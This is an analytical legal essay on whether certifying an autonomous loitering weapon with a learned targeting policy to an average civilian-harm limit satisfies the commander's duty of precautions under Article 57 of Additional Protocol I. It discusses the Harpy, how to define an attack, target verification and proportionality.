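# Whether certifying an autonomous weapon to an average limit on civilian harm satisfies the commander's duty of precautions in attack

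## The weapon, the certificate and the duty

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone choosing or approving each one. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades. International humanitarian law (IHL), the body of law on the conduct of war, requires the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it to take precautions in attack, which are steps to check the target and spare civilians. Engineers can train and test an autonomous weapon so that the civilian harm it causes, averaged over many missions, stays below a limit. But the duty of precautions applies to the particular attack that a commander is about to launch. Whether good average performance can satisfy that duty depends on how the weapon works, what the tests measure and exactly what the law requires.

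### Autonomous weapons and the Harpy

The United States Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select targets and apply force to them without further action by its operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find it among governments, campaign groups and scholars, including scholars who oppose the weapons. They contrast it with a much narrower view once held by the British defence ministry, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent. This allowed the ministry to say that it had no autonomous weapons. The standard view is more useful for a question about precautions because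 the legal difficulty begins as soon as no person picks the particular target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

The definition excludes much military automation. A drone does not qualify merely because it steers itself to a point on a map, nor does software that recommends targets to an officer. A missile that homes in on one radar its crew has already chosen is also excluded. As the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the target was chosen before launch and the missile only carries out that choice. A United Nations group of governmental experts makes the same exclusion in its draft text of June 2026, which covers systems that identify, select and engage a target but not those whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. Landmines are a borderline case. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous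 weapons, but Sari does not, because a mine compares nothing and just reacts to whatever sets it off.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike. A strike is one application of force to a person or object that the weapon has selected. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC stresses that the user therefore probably does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

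Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, an existing weapon of this kind. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). Sari describes how it works. Before launch, operators program an area for the Harpy to patrol. It flies there and orbits, comparing each radar emission it detects with a library of known hostile air-defence radars. If an emission matches, the Harpy dives onto the source with no further human confirmation, but it breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. The crew need not know beforehand where any radar is. According to Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon with IAI, a mission can last up to nine hours, so the last human decision may come long before the strike.

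Sari nevertheless puts the Harpy at the conservative end of the range. It senses hostile radar emissions, which also make the target lawful, so there is little room for confusion about what the object is. Its use also resembles most current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically direct autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can intervene.

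Manufacturers already offer weapons that can hunt more than radars. The Mini Harpy combines a radar-hunting seeker with a camera and infrared seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search for, and attack on, "both stationary and moving targets of all types", including targets that emit nothing. It also lists an ability to abort. A silent vehicle gives a weapon much less information than a radar does, so the weapon has to recognise it by its appearance or heat. Sari points out, about a comparable munition, that learned features of this sort are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. The reliability of the recognition depends on how closely the features correspond to those facts.

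### Behaviour learned from reward and cost

Engineers can write a weapon's rules by hand, or they can have a computer find them by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, which is high when things have gone well by the designers' standards. Over a great many attempts, training adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total reward. For a weapon, most of these attempts would have to take place in simulation. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a set of actions with a probability for each. A weapon policy determines what the weapon does in response to what its sensors detect, including whether it strikes.

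If the reward counted only destroyed enemy vehicles, training would favour strikes that destroy vehicles, regardless of harm to bystanders. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add a second number, the cost, for whatever the designers want to restrict. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a set limit. "Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process.

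One common training method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of civilian harm. The penalty per unit rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. This discourages civilian harm without forbidding it. A stricter kind of limit has to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits are hard to learn and that engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions. A limit on the average is therefore a design choice, popular because it is flexible and the mathematics is well developed.

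Some systems could keep learning after an army fields them. Lundgren and Wood think that almost certainly nobody could test such a weapon well enough to permit its use, and the ICRC regards weapons whose functioning changes after activation as potentially unlawful in themselves. Testing last month's policy would also provide little evidence of how today's behaves. The rest of the argument assumes a policy that stopped changing before the tests began, the assumption most favourable to anyone who wants to rely on those tests.

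### The launcher case

The discussion uses one hypothetical case throughout. An army wants to use a loitering weapon with a learned weapon policy to destroy the enemy's mobile rocket launchers. Because the launchers move, a commander often knows roughly where they operate but not where any one of them is. The commander marks out an area, sets a period of time and activates the weapon. It searches the area with a camera and an infrared sensor, and it may strike one or more launchers, something that is not a launcher, or nothing.

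Before the army received the weapon, a government testing body ran the policy through many trial missions and recorded the civilian deaths. It then issued a certificate, an official finding that average civilian deaths per mission stay under a stated limit, called the average harm limit. The test distribution is the mix of situations in the trials, with the frequency of each. The certificate and the commander are hypothetical, though the Mini Harpy suggests that the hardware is plausible.

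Rocket launchers make a good test case because they avoid several other disputes. They are military objectives by their nature, unlike a hotel where troops are staying, and the weapon does not target people, a use that the ICRC wants States to ban outright. But as Sari illustrates with the same example, knowing that rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets does not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. A real launcher may also be standing next to a house.

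The case deliberately departs in one respect from the ICRC's recommendations, which would confine autonomous weapons to places where there are no civilians, because an average limit on harm would have no effect if no civilians or civilian objects were in reach. Suppose the same weapon, with the same certificate and the same average, flies two missions on one day, one over empty grassland and the other along a road full of families leaving a town. The commander of the second mission has far more reason to ask how well that average predicts the harm on that road.

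### Additional Protocol I and the States outside it

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives the fullest statement of the duty of precautions. The Protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and protects the victims of international armed conflicts. It had 174 States party in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024) and 175 a year later, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The same page reports that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it, and that Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The treaty itself therefore does not bind Israel, which makes the Harpy, or the United States, whose definition of autonomous weapons is the one most people quote.

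Customary law fills much of this gap. A customary rule arises from what States generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds States whether or not they have joined a treaty with the same content. The ICRC (1995) took on a worldwide study of customary IHL partly because a treaty rule may not apply in a conflict if a State involved is not a party to the treaty. The study's chapter on the subject, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (2012), concludes that State practice has made the basic rule custom in both international and non-international conflicts: constant care to spare civilians, and all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. Sari also treats the duty to verify targets as custom. These rules cover autonomous weapons too, since the States party to the UN convention on conventional weapons affirmed in 2019 that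 IHL applies to such weapons.

Three rules matter most. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to refrain from, cancel or suspend an attack that would be unlawful.

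"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. For example, the urgency of destroying a target can affect which precautions a commander has to take. The ICRC acknowledges in its online casebook that much of the disagreement about precautions is about this word.

### The question

Can a commander fulfil the duty of precautions by relying on the weapon's certificate alone? Suppose that the commander in the launcher case has read the certificate, activates the weapon and takes no other steps to protect civilians, such as checking again who is in the area, having someone watch the flight or planning how to call off the attack. The weapon strikes a lorry and kills the family inside. When an investigator asks what precautions the commander took, the commander can cite only the certificate.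 The certificate could well be a sensible, even necessary, part of a commander's precautions without being the whole of them.

Whether the weapon is lawful in itself is a separate question. Article 36 of the Protocol requires States to review new weapons, and one test is whether the weapon can comply with the law in its normal or expected circumstances of use. Evidence from many trials suits this test because the test is about use in general. The launcher case assumes that the weapon has passed its review. That assumption is generous, since the ICRC doubts that some learning systems could pass, in particular complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. But a lawful weapon, such as a rifle, can still be used in an unlawful attack.

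Showing that the weapon does better than soldiers would not show that the commander took the required precautions. If it killed fewer civilians per mission than a human crew with the same task, that would be a strong reason to buy it, but the commander might still have skipped an easy check that would have saved the family in the lorry. Comparison is still relevant to the duty of precautions, because commanders must take care in choosing weapons, and the ICRC argues that this may sometimes require them to pick a non-autonomous one. That comparison is between the options open to the commander for this attack, and two long-run averages cannot settle it alone.

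The answer also affects who has to account for the deaths. A responsibility gap arises when a weapon causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Learned weapons raise this worry because the commander did not choose the object that the weapon struck, and the engineers who trained the policy knew nothing of the mission. Sari quotes the accountability provisions of the UN expert group's draft of June 2026, under which responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but that rule does not identify which person is responsible.

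If the certificate satisfies the duty, a commander who relied on it has breached no rule on precautions, and an investigator must find someone else to hold responsible for deaths within the limit or hold no one responsible. If it does not, the commander had more to do before activating the weapon, and perhaps afterwards, and may be held responsible for not doing it.

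## What counts as one attack

A duty that applies to each attack is hard to apply without knowing what counts as one attack. Suppose the weapon in the launcher case carries several small missiles. On one flight it fires two at a launcher in an orchard and, a minute later, a third at another launcher parked beside the first. Three hours later and 20 kilometres away, it fires a fourth at the family's lorry, which it has mistaken for a launcher. The commander only activated the weapon. Whether that amounted to one attack or four depends on how "attack" is defined.

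The definition of an attack also affects how useful the certificate is. The testing body measured civilian deaths per mission, and a mission is not a legal unit. If a whole mission or a whole campaign of missions counted as one attack, an average over missions might seem to be a figure for the attack itself.

### From one shot to a whole activation

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. It does not specify how large an attack is or when one begins and ends. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that lawyers had already had to ask which acts qualify when they considered mines, drones and cyber operations. This gap in the definition seldom matters when a soldier fires a rifle, because the decision and the shot are moments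 apart. With an autonomous weapon, one human decision can lead to many uses of force, some of them hours later.

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks that vagueness about the unit is an underappreciated part of the controversy over these weapons. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, considers a range of possible units, from narrowest to broadest: a single shot, all the shots at one target, a burst of shots at a small group, all the shots at targets that share some characteristic (which he calls a signature), and everything that follows from one activation. The orchard flight is four attacks if the unit is the shot, three if it is the target, two if it is the group, and one if it is the signature or the activation. Counting by signature oddly makes the number of attacks the commander launched depend partly on the machine's error, since the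 lorry falls into the same attack as the launchers only because the weapon mistook it for a launcher.

Lawyers often say that a human commander must make the legal determinations for each attack. If every shot counts as an attack, the commander has to judge before every shot, and a weapon that waits for that judgement is no longer autonomous. If an attack is everything the weapon does from activation until it stops, one judgement covers all of it, however long that takes and however far the weapon travels. Kwik argues that neither definition fits the principles or the practice of targeting, and proposes grouping engagements into attacks by how close together they are in time and space.

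The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates Kwik's method with a commander who uses one weapon twice in a day. At noon the commander activates it against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 3 p.m. the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting each shot as an attack gives 13 attacks, counting each target gives eight, counting each activation gives two, and Kwik's method gives five.

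The institute's summary leaves the explanation of its count of five attacks to the paper. The noon engagements probably count as one attack because the tanks of a platoon operate close together and the weapon engaged them in one short episode. The four tanks engaged in the afternoon stood apart from one another on the city's routes, so each would count as a separate attack, however many shots it took, even though all four engagements came from a single activation against a single type of target.

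For Kwik, the grouping determines how often the commander's duty to verify or cancel arises and which engagements the commander may weigh together when judging proportionality. The harm expected around the platoon would go into one judgement, while each tank on the city's routes would need its own. The weakness is that proximity is a matter of degree and depends on the context. The orchard and the lorry would leave little room for disagreement, but two careful commanders could disagree about launchers two kilometres and ten minutes apart.

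### When an attack begins

The ICRC's unit is almost as narrow as Kwik's second. In its view, there is an attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, whether with one strike or several at once. But it holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated. The orchard flight was therefore three attacks, all of which began before anybody knew there would be three. If the weapon had found nothing, there would presumably have been no attack, although the commander would still have had to make the same assessment beforehand.

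That need for assessment is the ICRC's main reason for the early start. Humans have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and an active autonomous weapon by definition selects and engages targets without them, so they must make the judgement before activating it. The ICRC can use a narrow unit without ruling out the technology because the commander judges all the possible strikes in advance, rather than between strikes. That judgement covers the whole area and period and allows for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC accepts that nobody can do this unless strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small. An average cannot replace this judgement, because it can stay low even when one of the possible strikes would plainly be unlawful.

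The law on landmines offers a supporting argument. A mine may explode months after the person who laid it has left, so Amended Protocol II, the 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, attaches its rules to the laying of the mine. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that Article 3(8) repeats part of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks but refers to indiscriminate "use", and counts any placement of a mine as use. Activating an autonomous weapon is probably the nearest equivalent to placing a mine. They allow one possible exception, for a weapon that is activated outside its operational area and starts searching only when it gets there. A launcher-hunting weapon sent from a distant airfield would fit that description, and its attacks might begin at the edge of the search area rather than on the runway.

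The analogy with mines is helpful but not decisive. The drafters may have written "use" because they thought laying a mine was an attack, or because they doubted it and wanted the same rules to apply anyway. A mine also stays where someone put it, whereas the launcher weapon crosses a whole area searching for something to strike.

The wording of Article 49 gives some support to the view that an attack begins only when the weapon releases force at a target it has selected. Switching on a machine that then circles for three hours is not obviously an act of violence, and if the machine finds no target it never hurts anyone. SIPRI (2023) gives the release of force as the latest point at which an attack has arguably begun, and the earliest as when the activated weapon starts comparing what it senses with a target profile. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest asking when a person or object comes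 into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects it, when the weapon first identifies it as a potential target, or as soon as the search begins, since everything in the area might be at risk from then on.

States and experts disagree about what counts as one attack. The United States told the UN expert group in 2019 that "mere activation" might not be an attack at all, and that a single firing might be only part of one. At a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm in November 2022, some participants held that every shot is an attack. SIPRI reports both positions and treats the question as unsettled. It also cites *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a paper written for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, for the argument that an attack must have some boundaries if the structure of the law is to survive. *Target profiles* describes sensing, analysis and force as a process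 that runs inside an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement. This description is useful because it identifies something the commander still decides, namely the limits within which the weapon operates on its own.

The starting point of an attack matters less than one might expect, because a commander owes precautions when activating the weapon even if the attack starts later. Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and people do both before it starts. SIPRI says more generally that obligations under IHL apply before an attack begins. If an attack begins only when force is released, the commander who activates the weapon is deciding upon future attacks. A later starting point may even make the certificate less useful, because it draws attention to the circumstances just before the strike, which are further removed from the trials than those at activation.

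Sari objects to the ICRC's position on different grounds, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual object the weapon is about to strike. On this argument, the duty lasts until the weapon has identified that object, so nobody can fulfil it completely at activation. An attack could still begin at activation, because the argument is about how long the duty lasts. In the launcher case, verification would still be incomplete three hours into the flight, when the lorry came into view.

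The end of an attack is no clearer than its beginning. If danger is the test, then according to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac an attack could end when the weapon stops searching, runs out of munitions, or is deactivated or destroyed. A commander who changes the target profile while the weapon is in flight may be starting a new attack, which presumably needs a new legal assessment, or only resuming a suspended one, which perhaps does not. An army that wanted to avoid new assessments would have a reason to call the change a resumption.

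### The attack "as a whole"

Armies have an older reason for counting several strikes as one attack. Destroying one of four bridges over a river achieves little while the other three stand, so if a commander had to justify each strike separately, none might seem worth any civilian harm. Ten States, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have therefore declared that they assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole" and not only of isolated parts of it. The US military's manual on the law of war takes the same position. The ICRC, which lists these positions, calls the issue a long-standing controversy.

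When forces carry out several attacks in a concerted manner, a commander may have to assess the advantage of each in light of the whole. But the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and whether an autonomous weapon's strikes belong to it depends on how they relate to one another, for instance whether they all serve to destroy a single composite objective. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons launched against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage alone, but the commander may count its contribution to opening up the system. If the strikes are not related in this way, the commander must consider the advantage of each expected strike separately.

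The concession is narrow, because even in the radar example the commander still assesses the proportionality of each expected strike and considers the wider operation only to judge what that strike would achieve. The States' formula also concerns military advantage. It does not follow that a commander may spread the civilian harm from one strike over all the others, or that a precaution that would spare the people near one radar becomes unnecessary because the other radars are in a desert.

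The ICRC's test also differs from Kwik's. Kwik is looking for the limits of a single attack, while the ICRC is asking what a commander may count as advantage. Two radars 50 kilometres apart can belong to one air-defence system, so they are related without being close. Two launchers from unrelated units may shelter under the same trees, which makes them close but perhaps not part of any common objective. Neither test supports combining the orchard with the lorry, because those strikes were far apart in time and space and killing a family contributed nothing to the destruction of the launchers.

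Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I also prohibits an attacker from treating clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a city, town or village as one. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consider it unresolved what this means for programming an autonomous weapon. The rule might forbid sending the weapon after several distinct targets in one mission without further guidance from the user, or it might allow this if the targets form part of a larger, coherent objective. On the stricter reading, launchers hidden in different districts of a town could not be treated as one target merely because the same weapon was sent to attack them all.

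### Does a wider attack turn the average into a figure for the attack?

In the more modest version, one activation is one attack. This removes a mismatch between the certificate, which is stated in deaths per mission, and the law, which applies to each attack. If a mission is an attack, both use the same unit, and strikes within the flight no longer need separate figures.

Calling the whole flight one attack allows the commander to add up the harm from all the strikes on that flight, but not to average in the harmless flights of other days. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.2 civilian deaths per mission. In nine of ten trials the weapon flew over empty country, where the expected number of deaths was zero, and in the tenth it flew over a busy road, where the expected number was two. The average is 0.2, so the weapon passes. A commander who then sends it over a busy road launches an attack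 with an expected toll of two, ten times the certified figure. One who sends it over grassland launches an attack with an expected toll of zero, so the certified figure is wrong for both attacks.

The other missions count only if the attack is defined broadly enough to include them. Suppose that the army plans a campaign of 50 missions against launchers over three months, with the same mix as in the trials, and calls the whole campaign one attack. With an average of 0.2 civilian deaths per mission, the army should expect ten deaths from that attack. The commander would then have to ask whether ten deaths, rather than the 0.2 on the certificate, are excessive in relation to everything the campaign is expected to achieve.

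Defining an attack this broadly would do little to reduce the commander's duties. The obligation to suspend or cancel the attack would last the full three months. If a flight in the second week killed a family on a road, the attack would still be in progress, and the commander would have to consider what those deaths implied about later flights. The broad definition also wouldn't excuse anyone from checking the five road missions where feasible, and those missions account for all ten expected deaths.

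Most campaigns could not count as one attack. Fifty flights over three months, against whatever launchers turn up in different valleys, clearly fail Kwik's test because they are not close together in time or space. The ICRC's test is a little easier to meet, because a campaign can have a planned end and a common purpose. But "destroying the enemy's launchers" could describe the purpose of every such flight in a war, and if that were enough to create one attack, the requirement of defined limits would exclude almost nothing. The American position leaves more room, since under it one firing may be only part of an attack, but the United States would not necessarily accept an attack lasting three months.

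Several strikes can sometimes be treated as one attack. For example, an army might send twelve of the weapons into one valley within an hour to destroy a single battery of launchers before an assault. On either test, the commander has a good case for considering these strikes together, because they are close together, serve one objective and belong to an operation with a clear end. If testers had recorded an average of 0.1 deaths per mission in similar valleys, the commander could reasonably expect about 1.2 deaths from the twelve flights and weigh that total against the value of destroying the battery. The average produces a figure for the attack here because the trials resembled this valley and the commander multiplied the average by the number of flights. If one of the twelve routes crosses a farm and could easily go round it, the commander still has to change the route.

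The certificate in the launcher case has no such connection to a particular operation. It is based on trials, perhaps over test ranges and in simulation, against targets that belonged to no enemy. The trials were not acts of violence against an adversary, so they cannot be part of an attack under even the broadest reading of Article 49. They can still be evidence of what the weapon will do on the road. The quality of that evidence depends on how closely the trials resembled conditions there, not on how "attack" is defined.

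## What Article 57 requires for each attack

Trial results can be evidence about a coming attack, but the commander's duties come from Article 57, which does not mention tests. The table lists the article's eight duties in treaty order, from the text in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977).

| Provision | Duty | Who has it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Nobody named | None stated |
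| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Everything feasible |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | All feasible precautions |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | None stated |
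| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that is not military or has special protection, or if the expected harm would be excessive | Nobody named | Once this "becomes apparent" |
| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians | Nobody named | Unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | Among targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Nobody named | When a choice is possible |
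| 57(4) | In operations at sea or in the air, take precautions to avoid civilian deaths and damage to civilian objects | Each party to the conflict | All reasonable precautions |

The word "feasible" limits only two of the eight duties, verifying the target and choosing weapons and methods. A commander can argue that a further check was impracticable, but that is no defence for launching an attack whose expected civilian harm was excessive. The launcher weapon flies, so Article 57(4) also applies to it. The other duties still apply, because Article 49(3) extends the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians to all attacks from the air against targets on land.

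Three of the duties bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically fulfil them, but Sari finds that State practice has since extended the duties to lower ranks. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to attack. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 5 – Rules of Combat* tells all members of the Canadian forces to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The commander in the launcher case chose the area and time and activated the weapon, and therefore decided upon the attack, whatever their rank. The testing body did not decide upon the attack, because it knew nothing of the mission.

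Constant care is the vaguest of the eight duties, and lawyers often read it as a preamble. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that it has legal force of its own because it covers all "military operations", including manoeuvres and troop movements before any fighting. So even if the attack begins only when a circling weapon releases a missile, the commander owes civilians care during the three-hour search, for instance by passing on a report that families have started to use the road.

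### Verifying the target

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working rocket launcher easily meets both conditions. The ICRC stresses that an object can gain or lose this status. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is doing so. A launcher's status is more stable, because launchers are military by nature. But destroying a burnt-out launcher would probably bring no military advantage, even though its shape might still match the weapon's target profile.

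Article 57 does not require the attacker to be right about the target. In 1971 government experts objected that a duty to identify targets would be too heavy a burden on commanders who lacked the intelligence to be certain. The ICRC's *Draft additional protocols*, published in 1973, offered two versions. Under the first, planners "shall ensure" that targets are duly identified as military objectives, and under the second they "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. According to Sari, the United Kingdom preferred the second because the first implied an unrealistic absolute obligation. Belgium cited the civil law distinction between a duty to use certain means and a duty to achieve a result, and said that precautions were a duty of means. The States finally agreed to require attackers to do "everything feasible".

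Lawyers call the duty of precautions an obligation of conduct. A commander who made every practicable check has not breached it if the weapon hit a lorry instead of a launcher, but one who checked nothing has breached it even if the weapon hit the launcher. The certificate is hard to apply to this duty because it reports the results of past missions, while the duty concerns what people did before the current one.

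What is feasible depends on the commander's situation. Sari lists several factors, including the risk to the troops who would have to gather more information, competing demands on scarce reconnaissance, and the weapons available. The ICRC adds the need to keep certain weapons for later attacks on targets that are more important or more dangerous to civilians. In Quéguiner's view, armies do not have to own sophisticated sensors, but they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. If a reconnaissance drone is idle near the search area and could photograph the road in ten minutes, the commander in the launcher case should send it. If the only drone is guiding troops out of an ambush, the commander may be entitled to leave it there.

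### How certain the attacker must be

Some doubt usually remains after every feasible check, and there is no agreement on how much an attacker may accept. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even in cases of "slight doubt". Sari describes this standard as widely rejected, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. The British manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and excludes "mere speculation".

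The choice of standard can change whether an object may be attacked. Suppose the launcher weapon's software is well calibrated, so that of all the objects it rates as 60 per cent likely to be launchers, six in ten are. Striking at 60 per cent would satisfy the Norwegian wording, but few people would call that likelihood reasonable certainty, because four in ten of those strikes would hit something else.

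Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of being wrong, and considers the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. This seems right for the launcher case, where a mistake over empty grassland might destroy an abandoned tractor and the same mistake on the road might kill a family. A single confidence setting, chosen before anybody knew where the weapon would fly, could be strict enough for the grassland but much too lax for the road.

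Article 52(3) of the Protocol also covers cases of doubt, presuming that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. A family's lorry presumably qualifies. But the presumption applies only if a person or the software flags doubt, so it does not protect the family if the software misidentifies the lorry with high confidence and no other check raises doubt.

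### The particular object

Sari divides verification into four components. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, determines the target's legal status, and confirms that the object about to be struck is the one it has assessed. Sari calls this last component individuation.

Before activating the launcher weapon, the commander can settle the legal status of the type of launcher it will look for, gather information about the area, and judge the quality of that information. Test results are useful, especially if they show how often the weapon mistakes other vehicles for launchers on roads like this one. Individuation cannot happen until the weapon has found something.

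This last component is fairly simple for the Harpy, which strikes as soon as it has confirmed a hostile radar. Sari contrasts it with a system modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets from learned features. In his scenario the weapon searches an area, ranks what it finds and must then keep track of its chosen target until it strikes. If the launcher weapon loses sight of a launcher behind a barn and starts tracking a lorry on the far side, the earlier identification is useless. The Norwegian manual already requires soldiers to identify a person again if they have lost sight of him.

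Sari argues that attackers must verify the individual object, not just its category, and first cites the treaty's wording. The attacker must verify "the objectives to be attacked", and Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. The drafting history is consistent with this, since the ICRC's 1973 commentary discussed what the parties must know "in a given case". The American military manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target, and the Norwegian manual refers to locating "the right person".

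Sari also relies on judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar* (2005), about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the trial chamber did not accept a mere assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević* (2009), the appeals chamber rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. It required civilian and military targets to be distinguished case by case, based on the status of the people targeted in specific incidents.

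None of these authorities concerned a weapon that finds its own targets. The cases were criminal trials over bombardments directed by people, and a phrase like "the intended target" makes sense only if somebody had a target in mind. But *Milošević* is still close to the launcher case, because showing that an area was mostly military did not make an attack on a particular group of people there lawful. Evidence that a weapon mostly hits launchers likewise seems insufficient to make its attack on a particular lorry lawful.

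Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification when the weapon is activated, because there is no specific object to verify yet. Ordinary targeting procedure supports his conclusion. NATO staff may confirm that a target is lawful days or weeks beforehand, but the alliance's doctrine still calls for positive identification of the object immediately before the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also state that putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty. Such a listing at least concerns an identified target, while the certificate covers a weapon that has not yet found one.

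The ICRC disagrees with Sari about the timing and wants the commander to judge every possible strike at activation. On both views the commander needs more than the average, and on Sari's view part of the duty cannot be completed until the weapon has identified its target. Whether a machine may then complete that part is a separate dispute.

### Choices before launch

The commander must also choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, even if the target is certainly a launcher and the expected harm is not excessive. Quéguiner argues that this duty covers more than accurate bombing in towns. It can apply to the timing of an attack, as when American forces in Iraq in 2003 tried to bomb urban areas at night, after people had left the streets. It can also apply to the direction of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that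 bombs falling short or long would land in the river rather than on houses.

For the launcher weapon, the equivalent choices are the boundary of the search area, the length of the search, the time of day and the size of the warhead. If the launchers usually hide in the orchards and the families keep to the road, drawing the boundary 500 metres short of the road may put the army at very little disadvantage. The duty would then require the commander to draw it there, however good the weapon's record is.

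The duty also covers the choice of weapon. A State has no obligation to buy the most precise weapons, but Quéguiner argues that it must use those it has when this is practically possible. Many other lawyers have argued that armies may choose freely as long as the harm is proportionate. The certificate could help the commander choose. If a crewed drone with a smaller warhead is also available, the commander needs to know how both would perform around these orchards, and trial results from similar terrain would be much better than a guess.

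Article 57(3) applies when several targets offer a similar advantage. Quéguiner's example is a telephone exchange in a town and the transmission lines far outside it. If cutting the lines would give the same advantage, the attacker must cut them instead. Suppose the launcher weapon finds two similar launchers at once, one alone in a field and one beside an occupied house. It should attack the one in the field, but the commander could not have made that choice at activation, when nobody knew either launcher was there. The commander could only select a weapon whose policy makes such choices properly, or arrange for a person to make them.

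The duty to warn is the oldest of the eight. It was easy to carry out in a siege, because the defenders could not move the fortress and the attacker lost nothing by announcing a bombardment. Aircraft made surprise more valuable, and some writers have called the duty obsolete, but Quéguiner points out that modern treaties and manuals retain it. Rocket launchers can drive away, so announcing the place and hour of the search would probably let them escape. A broadcast telling people to keep off a certain road after dark might not, and the commander would have to consider it.

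### Expected harm and the reasonable commander

The rule against disproportionate attacks concerns harm that "may be expected", so the commander has to judge it before attacking. Courts also assess the decision by what the attacker could have known at the time. When the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 of crimes committed during the siege of Sarajevo, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. In the *Karadžić* appeal of 2019, judges applied a similar test to the target itself and asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was contributing to military action.

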